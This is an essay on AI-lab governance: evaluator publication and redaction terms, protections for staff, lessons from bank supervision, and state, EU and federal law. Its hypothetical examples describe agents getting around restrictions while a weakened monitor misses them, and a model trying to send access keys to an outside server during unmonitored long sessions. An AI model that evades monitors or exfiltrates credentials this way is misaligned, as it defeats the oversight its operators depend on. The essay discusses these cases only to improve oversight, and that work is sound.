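Requiring a lab's approval before publication makes the lab more willing to share information and gives it a chance to correct mistakes. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to reports by METR and Apollo Research published after such a review. But readers can't tell when a lab has blocked a report. If ten evaluators each write one and the lab blocks the three most damaging, the public sees only the seven reassuring ones.

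Fixed categories for redaction protect the conclusions better. Before anyone knows the results, the lab and the evaluators agree on a list of categories, such as customer data or working instructions for an attack. The lab may remove only what falls under them, so it can't add a category because it dislikes a finding. METR used a related arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, which could decide what non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over that version.

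How much the evaluators can publish depends on how broad the categories of information a lab may redact are. A category such as "training methods" would cover much of what embedded evaluators are there to examine, even though it sounds reasonable. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of research acceleration, for instance, removed most of its best evidence.

Evaluators can make up for some of this if they are allowed to tell readers how the redactions affect the report. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot report on sabotage, and METR commented publicly on the cuts. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement, but someone outside Anthropic had compared the two versions.

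A gap in this right became visible a few months later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The report nevertheless relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarised, such as an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A lab can therefore avoid comment on what it withholds by summarising evidence instead of redacting it, whether or not it means to, so the right should cover omissions too.

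In a confidential report to a regulator, the evaluators could include every secret, and an official with no stake in the company could decide whether it had a good reason to withhold any of them. The public would still learn nothing directly and would depend on the regulator to act, so a confidential report would be a useful addition to a published one but a poor substitute for it.

### The negotiations of October 2026

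In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past the issue.

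The companies discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work to keep secrets from reaching rivals. The observers' presence would also have discouraged staff from talking to the evaluators.

Anthropic answered that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

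These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports, but a power to redact confidential information can amount to nearly the same thing if "confidential" means everything that isn't already public. That definition would cover almost everything worth reporting for someone who works inside a lab. Reuters had seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

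Evaluators may also hold back when no clause requires it. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and what they cut. A right to publish would not remove that pressure while the lab can decide whom to invite next time.

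### The terms that followed

Anthropic announced METR's terms on 15 October. According to Clubic, METR may publish its analysis of the company's risk level, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

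Second-tier evaluators can publish on the same conditions, while first-tier ones still need approval. Newer partners start with less freedom to publish while Anthropic learns whether they have the necessary skills and can keep information confidential. The precaution is reasonable, but it is awkward that Anthropic can presumably block the first reports from Accenture, a new partner and the evaluator that Anthropic pays directly.

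OpenAI's November agreements give the evaluators more control than its 2025 contracts did. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged subversion and one on the remaining questions about testing, internal use and detection. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Apollo said that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

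A separate rule covers what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with OpenAI's staff unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some justification, because an engineer may misremember a date or guess at a manager's motives, and publishing the guess could do unfair damage. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that it has a process for supplying statements about things assessors learn informally.

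Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Other evaluators could usefully publish such a list, since it lets readers see where the assessors wanted to look.

A second restriction is harder to defend. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The public report will therefore cover only released models, even though one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a lab was to learn about models before their release.

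The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can hear disputes about redactions. This is the closest the agreements come to a confidential report to a regulator. The committee can press the company's managers, but it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, not the government.

### One finding under each set of terms

Suppose a lab has publicly claimed that its monitor catches 90% of its agents' attempts to get around restrictions. Evaluators stage 200 such attempts with an unreleased model, and the monitor catches 120, or 60%. The training records show that the lab had begun to reward the model for shorter reasoning, which left the monitor with less to read. An engineer tells the evaluators that she warned her manager about this two months earlier, and that the manager kept the reward because it saved computing power.

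The evaluators now have three things to report, and what the public reads about each depends on the agreement.

| Terms | That the monitor fails | Why it fails | That a manager knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the lab (Anthropic's first tier) | Only if the lab agrees | Only if the lab agrees | Only if the lab agrees |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Probably not in detail, though METR can object publicly to the cut | Yes, unless it falls in a fixed category |
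| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes | Perhaps not, but Apollo can explain what readers lose | Only with an attestation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No, because the model is internal | No | No |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Only if the regulator acts or publishes | Only if the regulator publishes | Only if the regulator acts or publishes |

METR's readers would learn that the monitor had missed 80 of 200 attempts, that some change in training was responsible, and that a manager had heard about it and carried on. For most purposes this is enough to hold the company to account, but readers could not tell whether other labs should avoid the same change.

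Apollo's report could be just as clear about the monitor, but the engineer's warning is harder to confirm. A message from her to the manager would prove it, but OpenAI's assessors can't search the company's Slack, so Apollo would probably have to ask for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that an employee had told Apollo something relevant and that the company would not confirm it, and they might suspect the worst, perhaps wrongly.

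The request could also expose the engineer. If OpenAI had approved ten people for interviews and only two had worked on that reward, it could use Apollo's request to narrow the source to those two. Apollo could make her harder to identify by asking OpenAI to confirm a dozen facts at once, most of them from documents. Even so, an engineer who understood the rule might say nothing.

Under Transluce's terms, the board committee would receive the full finding and might well insist on a repair, but customers and legislators would go on believing the 90% claim.

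### The staff who talk to evaluators

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for handling sensitive information outside its procedures. The company said their violations included work with an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The researchers were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that reports did not identify the information or the group that received it.

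Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

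Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

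OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. The company would not discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

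Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from what the researchers and the company have published, and each has an interest in its own version. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the agreement it signed with METR in November is evidence against that.

Even if the dismissals were fair, OpenAI's silence about the details makes their effect on other employees worse. Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why." If engineers knew that the three had, say, sent files to a private account, they could avoid doing the same. Because they know only that the dismissals had something to do with an outside evaluator, they will probably avoid the evaluators.

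OpenAI's written protections are better suited to someone who wants to make a complaint. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and expects them to use the channels it lists. It provides an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier lab. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

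METR and Apollo Research are not government agencies, so the right to report to an agency doesn't cover a conversation with them. The promise about raising concerns covers it only if the company treats evaluators as one of its channels for doing so. Many of the most useful conversations aren't complaints. An engineer who explains how a grader works, or mentions that a log is incomplete, is not raising a concern under any policy. If the company later decides she revealed too much, a rule against retaliation may not help her, because the company will say it is punishing a breach of confidence.

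She needs permission in advance. Anthropic's encouragement to its staff to share information with METR's team partly meets this need. A lab could go further and write into its agreement with the evaluators both the permission and a promise to correct honest mistakes without punishing them. Before disciplining anyone over contact with evaluators, the lab would have to give that person written reasons and let someone outside its management review them. OpenAI says it is already "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so such a clause should require little change there.

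## Keeping the team independent and heard, as bank supervisors have tried to

Even if a lab lets its engineers talk freely, evaluators still have to ask awkward questions, and the evaluators' managers have to act on the answers. Amodei and Anthropic both cited banking as a precedent for embedding evaluators. According to Clubic, Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. American supervisors have done this for decades, with some measurable success and several well-documented failures.

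### How examiners work inside a large bank

The largest American banks usually have at least two federal supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises their parent companies through its twelve regional Reserve Banks, and the one in New York covers much of Wall Street. The agencies choose the examiners without the bank's input. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase.

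Examiners read the bank's internal reports on trading losses, unpaid loans and breaches of its own risk limits. They also review documents on site and interview managers, as PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) describes. Until the early 1990s, supervisors mostly visited once a year and judged the quality of a bank's loans on a given date. Since then, they have spent much more time assessing how a bank manages risk, which depends heavily on judgement.

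Bank supervisors can also see material that METR cannot. Under federal law, a bank that shows its supervisor legally privileged documents keeps the right to withhold them from everyone else. A lab that showed its lawyers' account of an incident to a nonprofit like METR could lose that right, so Anthropic has a sound reason for excluding such documents. Congress could remove that reason by extending the same protection to documents shared with evaluators.

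Suppose an examiner notices that a trading desk has exceeded its loss limit four times in a month and that a manager raised the limit each time. The examiner asks for the records of those decisions and raises the problem with the rest of the team. If the agency agrees that the problem is serious, it sends the bank a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that describes the concern and usually sets a timetable. The bank drafts a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track progress. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, explain that a bank that is slow to comply may face a public enforcement order, a fine, or limits on its growth, dividends and takeovers.

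Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, added that examiners can force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close a bank. 凤凰网科技 reported her comments to CNBC in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

Most of this process is secret. Supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5, and generally do not disclose matters requiring attention. Examiners can compel a bank to act, but because of this secrecy they seldom warn the public about it. METR is in nearly the opposite position at Anthropic.

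### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

Supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, economists at the New York Fed, avoided this problem by using the borders of the twelve Federal Reserve districts. A medium-sized bank may be among the five largest in one district, while a bank of the same size in the New York district ranks much lower. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, a top-five bank received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than a bank of similar size outside the top five.

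The economists matched top-ranked banks with banks in other districts that were similar in size, complexity, share of local deposits and types of lending. The share of loans that were non-performing was 15 to 25% lower at the top-ranked banks, and their earnings were steadier. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10% fall in earnings volatility. The economists equated this with an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The benefit was larger in downturns. The extra attention did not noticeably reduce profits or growth, as Liberty Street Economics (2020) also stressed.

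This is good evidence, though it comes from employees of one of the supervisors. Managers of the biggest bank in a small district might be cautious for reasons other than supervision, which the authors could not completely rule out. They also measured the hours of supervision but could not measure its quality. They could only suggest how supervision helped, for instance by giving a bank's own risk managers more influence over its business managers. If so, the same might happen at a lab, where safety staff could use an outsider's interest to get their concerns heard.

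In 1983 the federal agency responsible for savings and loan associations (lenders that mainly made home loans) moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff refused to move, and examinations became less frequent until the agency had replaced those staff. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Federal Reserve economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that lenders in the district responded by making riskier loans, growing faster and relying more on low-quality capital.

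The staff left because of an office move, not anything the lenders had done, so the episode is close to an experiment. But it covers a single district in a decade when falling oil prices also hurt lenders there, so the authors had to separate the two effects. The result still agrees with the larger study. Hirtle and colleagues also cite research linking the closure of nearby supervisory offices to more risk and lower profits.

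Both studies compare more supervision with less, under agencies that could punish a bank. They support giving outsiders enough time and staff. But neither compares examiners based inside a bank with equally powerful examiners based elsewhere, so the case for placing outsiders inside a lab has to rest on other grounds. The studies also don't test observers whose only power is to publish.

### Missing reports at JPMorgan

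In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The positions belonged to the chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, and were so large that other traders nicknamed the man who held them the "London Whale".

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio's performance out of reports to the OCC. In early 2012, as the losses grew, the bank also stopped sending some of the office's regular performance data, and the OCC did not notice.

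The OCC had other warnings. Between January and April, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. The bank's routine reports contained evidence of these breaches, but the examiners did not investigate them. One of the limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary conditions. After the office exceeded that limit for several days in January, the bank adopted a new model that cut the office's estimate by about half.

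The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had identified risks in the chief investment office and planned examinations for 2008 and 2010. They carried out neither examination and did not discuss them with the OCC, which might have done the work instead.

The bank is to blame for withholding information, and the supervisors for not following up on the information they had. An embedded team needs a different precaution against each failure. It can keep a list of the reports it expects each week and ask about any that do not arrive. When a lab changes how it measures a risk, the team can also calculate that risk by the old method.

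Suppose a lab replaces the monitor that reads its agents' transcripts, and flagged transcripts fall from 40 per thousand to 20. The evaluators run the old monitor on the new transcripts, and it still flags 40 per thousand. The agents have probably not improved. The new monitor may be better at ignoring false alarms, or it may be missing half the real problems, so the team should read the transcripts on which the monitors disagree.

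### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed staff and delivered a confidential report in 2009. He found that employees were afraid to contradict their superiors and that their habit of seeking consensus removed the sharpest points from their work. Supervisors also deferred to banks, partly because they trusted markets to correct themselves. One supervisor told Beim he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

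Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, and she sued, saying her superiors had pressed her to change her conclusion. The New York Fed denied the allegations and said it based personnel decisions on performance. A judge dismissed the case in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was true.

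Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in September 2014. In one discussion of a deal that had troubled the supervisors, a colleague worried that being too hard on Goldman might discourage it from volunteering information. The recordings fit what Beim had described three years earlier, but they do not show why the New York Fed fired her.

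METR and Redwood Research had a similar worry when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack, because developers might not invite outsiders in again. Both groups depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The New York Fed's examiner hesitated even though the Fed could demand information from Goldman by law. Legal powers would therefore help evaluators but would not remove their wish to stay on good terms with the people they see every day.

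In 2014, the Federal Reserve's board asked its inspector general to examine whether dissenting views reached decision-makers. His 2016 report found that employees' willingness to speak up varied between Reserve Banks and depended partly on how the banks' leaders behaved. So an honest examiner with excellent access may still achieve little if their own managers dislike disagreement.

An evaluation organisation could require each team member to write down their own view of the main risks before the team discusses them. Members who still disagree with the final report could add a short dissent, which the lab could redact only on the same terms as the rest of the report. This would take a few hours per report and make it much harder for a team to drop an uncomfortable view while agreeing on wording.

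### Slow escalation at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from about $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, mostly with deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, whose value fell when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

In a review published that April, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, counted 31 open supervisory findings at SVB when it failed, about three times as many as at comparable banks. Supervisors had lowered SVB's rating for governance and controls in August 2022 and begun preparing an enforcement agreement, but they had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. GAO also concluded that regulators had identified problems at the bank but had not escalated them in time.

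Barr's review also describes errors of judgement. Supervisors had long rated the bank's management of interest-rate risk as satisfactory, although the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits. Barr blamed part of the delay on a shift in policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, which he said had led staff to collect more evidence before acting. Quarles rejected that explanation. Barr was reviewing his own institution and criticising a political rival's policy, so the timeline is firmer evidence than his explanation of the delay.

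SVB's supervisors had access to the bank and had issued findings on its governance problems. But with 31 findings open, the few that could sink the bank may have been hard to pick out. An embedded team could reduce this risk by ranking its findings and giving the lab a date by which it must respond to the top three. Because it is easier to wait for one more test than to escalate, a missed date would require a senior colleague outside the team to decide within a week whether to raise the matter with the lab's board or extend the deadline, and to record the reason.

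### Rotation, distance and bans on later jobs

Supervisors have tried to prevent capture by rotating examiners. The OCC generally reassigns the lead examiner of a large bank after five years. As with resident inspectors at nuclear plants, newcomers may be more objective, but they know less. The inspector general who examined the London Whale case found that the New York Fed's JPMorgan team had lost much of its knowledge of the bank's chief investment office through a reorganisation in 2011, shortly before the losses.

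Research on state-chartered banks offers indirect evidence for using a second team. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both examined the same banks, the difference came largely from the examiners. Alternating between them exposes leniency that would go unnoticed under one supervisor, but it also gives banks conflicting messages.

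Hirtle and colleagues cite a related study which found that banks that switched between national and state charters typically received a better rating from their new supervisor. So even under government supervision, banks have some room to choose a more lenient supervisor.

A more direct remedy is to move examiners out of the bank's offices. A panel of foreign supervisors that reviewed the OCC in 2013 advised it to reconsider keeping them there. Examiners who work elsewhere have less social contact with bankers, but they also miss casual conversations in which someone mentions a problem. There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Research on office closures suggests that distance weakens supervision, but moving examiners to another city is a much bigger change than moving them to the next block.

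The Federal Reserve also gave people outside the resident team more say. From 2010, a committee drawn from its board and several Reserve Banks coordinated supervision of the largest firms and compared them with one another. Examiners who had grown too attached to one bank then had to defend its rating to colleagues without that attachment. It is hard to say how much this helped, because Congress and the Federal Reserve introduced stricter capital rules and stress tests at about the same time. Adding reviewers can also cause delay, which was the problem at SVB.

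The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job at the bank in 2002, and Senate investigators later criticised how he had handled its weak controls on money laundering. Congress responded to the scandal with a 2004 law that makes senior examiners wait one year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they supervised. The Federal Reserve extended its own restrictions on later employment to more staff in 2016.

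The evidence for such bans is weaker than the Riggs story suggests. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. That pattern is more consistent with banks hiring people who understand strict rules than with banks rewarding lenient examiners. A one-year ban imposes little burden and protects against the worst cases, but these findings give AI evaluators little reason to adopt a longer one.

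For METR's six people at Anthropic, partial rotation looks like the best compromise. If METR replaced two of them every six months, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and four would always have at least six months' experience. Two other METR employees, who would sign the same confidentiality agreements but never work in Anthropic's offices, could question the team's conclusions before publication. METR now separates the team from its other staff, which prevents leaks but also keeps away the colleagues best placed to notice if the team has become too comfortable.

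### Lighter bank supervision since 2025

American supervisors are now loosening their system. Michelle Bowman became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in June 2025. That autumn the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and documentation. It also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30% by the end of 2026. In October the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed similar limits on matters requiring attention. From January 2026, the OCC also dropped some fixed examination requirements for smaller banks.

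One argument for the change is SVB, whose supervisors had recorded dozens of weaknesses but still underestimated ordinary interest-rate risk. Banks have wanted a narrower focus too, and PwC, which advises them, argued in August 2025 that it would free supervisors to concentrate on material and emerging risks.

The London Whale case suggests the opposite. In 2010 the OCC told the chief investment office to document its investment policies and decisions better, and the office's head complained about this to the lead examiner for 45 minutes. The finding was about weak procedures, which are often all an examiner can see before losses occur. The office was not yet losing money, but it lost billions two years later.

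In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also changed its rating system for large banks. The system grades capital, liquidity, and governance and controls separately, and a bank can now count as "well managed" with a moderately deficient grade in one of the three. SVB had received such a grade for governance in August 2022. No severe downturn has tested the new rules, so their effect on bank failures is unknown.

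A rule that evaluators should pursue only material harm would be premature for AI labs. Bank supervisors have a reasonable idea of which numbers are material, but it is less clear which harms from AI are.

### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

The comparison with banks is strongest on the original problem. A lab, like a bank, knows far more about its risks than outsiders do, and its managers may gain from a gamble whose worst losses would fall on other people. An outsider who stays for months can learn which reports matter and which staff are worried, but that closeness can also make the outsider reluctant to offend the staff.

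Unlike bank supervisors, evaluators had no legal power in 2026 to order Anthropic or OpenAI to stop anything. Hill thought that if a lab chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, they look much like an internal compliance department. Her description only partly fits METR's position at Anthropic, because METR, unlike a compliance department, can publish criticism without the company's consent. But it is a fair warning about evaluators with weaker terms. 凤凰网科技 also reported her view that bank supervision is imperfect and that its cost can favour large firms over smaller competitors.

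The difference in measurement may matter as much. At the end of 2022, the bonds SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and its shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. An examiner could compare those two numbers and see that a forced sale of the bonds would nearly wipe out the bank's equity. Supervisors still reacted too slowly, but they didn't need new scientific methods to recognise the danger.

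METR had no such calculation when it studied the speed of Anthropic's research. Over about 11 weeks, its staff analysed internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, members of the team disagreed about parts of the analysis. There is no agreed speed at which research becomes too dangerous, so a lab could accept every figure in such a report and still reject its conclusion.

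Bank supervisors also have much more experience than AI evaluators. Tahyar (2025), a lawyer who represents banks, told Congress that bank examinations began well before the New Deal introduced federal deposit insurance in the 1930s. Examiners have seen thousands of banks fail and can compare a worrying bank with many others. AI evaluators have only a few labs to compare, and confidentiality rules limit even those comparisons.

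Some protections against capture need neither legal powers nor a settled science. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its embedded team, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Each measure addresses a weakness that banking has exposed. Private interviews let a worried employee bypass a deferential manager, and openness about limits lets readers know when evaluators haven't received information, as with the missing reports at JPMorgan. Prompt publication would have been the most useful of the three at SVB, whose depositors knew nothing of the 31 findings. It also has the least precedent in banking, where supervisors keep findings confidential partly because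 a published warning can start a run. Labs have no depositors who might panic, so their evaluators can publish sooner.

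## Giving the findings consequences

Prompt publication alerts outsiders to a danger but does not oblige the lab to act on it. None of the terms Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 lets an evaluator stop a training run or hold back a release.

### What evaluators can do if a lab disagrees

METR's team can take a problem directly to Anthropic's engineers and then to their managers. The announced terms don't mention any duty for executives to reply, or any right for METR to bring a finding to the board. If METR can't persuade Anthropic, it can publish.

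OpenAI's assessors have a clearer way to escalate their findings, because a board committee will receive them unredacted. But the announced terms do not require the committee to decide whether training should continue.

Suppose that on 1 June evaluators discover that a lab's monitor skips every agent session longer than six hours. In two of the skipped sessions, the lab's newest model tried to send access keys to an outside server. The lab plans to release the model on 15 June. The evaluators can tell the engineers the same afternoon, but if a manager postpones the repair until after the launch, the evaluators can only start writing a report. The report might not be ready before the release, given that METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 11 weeks.

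### Ways to make a lab respond

The lightest obligation would be for a named executive to answer a finding in writing within, say, five working days, either accepting it and setting a date for the repair or rejecting it and giving reasons. The evaluators would publish the answer with their report. In the example, the answer would arrive by 8 June, a week before the release. The executive could still write that the company was looking into it, and launch on time. Accepted findings can also pile up, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, so the evaluators rather than the lab should decide when a finding is closed.

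A board committee could overrule the executive. The White House Accord already commits its signatories to have such a committee, but one that meets quarterly might not hear about a finding for almost three months. Evaluators would need the right to call a meeting within two days and to speak to the directors without managers present.

Directors may also hesitate because a delay can cost shareholders money. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and at the end of that month it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will not always punish caution.

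Mandatory incident reports would also inform a government agency, which could warn other labs. Anthropic's legislative framework of June 2026 would give labs 15 days to report serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Even under that deadline, the lab in the example could report on 16 June, the day after the release. The lab would usually also decide whether anything reportable had happened. It might call the gap in the monitor a weakness rather than an incident, and dismiss the two sessions as harmless failures. The law could let evaluators file reports themselves, but an agency without the staff or power to follow up might just store them.

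A stricter rule would make training or release wait for a review by the government or a licensed evaluator. Such a rule has to settle what happens if the review is late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews each provision of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, under which the evaluator could not block a model and a missed deadline would let the developer release it. If the agency were understaffed, models could then be released before their reviews were finished. If models had to wait instead, the same agency could hold up every lab in the country, including those whose reviews would find nothing wrong. A tolerable compromise would be a fixed waiting period that the reviewer could extend once, with written reasons that the lab could challenge in court.

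Reviews before release would also miss the main danger in the example, since the company is already using the model internally. A review would have to come before internal deployment, or the reviewer would need the power to suspend that deployment.

An authority with blocking power could act within hours if the law let it issue the order first and hold a hearing afterwards. It might still act too late, because its officials would have to justify an expensive order while the evidence was uncertain. It might also use the power to punish a company the government disliked. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted any blocking power limited to four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

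A lab needs no change in the law to promise written answers and emergency board meetings, and it could do so next week. It should, because most findings will be faults it can repair in days. The other routes matter when the lab and its evaluators disagree about something serious, and they depend mostly on legislation.

### State and European law

American states began by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lab could argue in good faith that two failed attempts to send out access keys did not meet that test.

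New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, so in the example the state would hear by 4 June. The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. That is very little for a company that had just listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Hot Air, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, but only from 2028, which is too late for any model trained in 2026. California's two laws of September 2026 concern the people who do the checking. AB 1405 creates the registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations. A registry may help a board or a court decide whose findings to trust, but it does not by itself oblige a lab to act on them.

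The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

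A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. A critical report by METR could therefore start the process even though METR has no formal role in it. But withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop its developer from using it in California to build the next one.

### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies' practices and how they respond to the risks they detect. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic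 risk".

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the procedure. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. A developer could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A year of fines for one violation at the maximum rate would total $3.65 billion, about a quarter of one per cent of Anthropic's value at listing, so executives would probably worry more about prosecution.

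The weak point is the word "imminent", because by the time officials can show that a catastrophe is close, the lab may have had months to fix the cause. In the June example, a monitor with a large gap and two failed attempts would probably not qualify. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more tools for making companies close known gaps early. For instance, a power to order a repair within 30 days would suit most of the problems an embedded team is likely to find.

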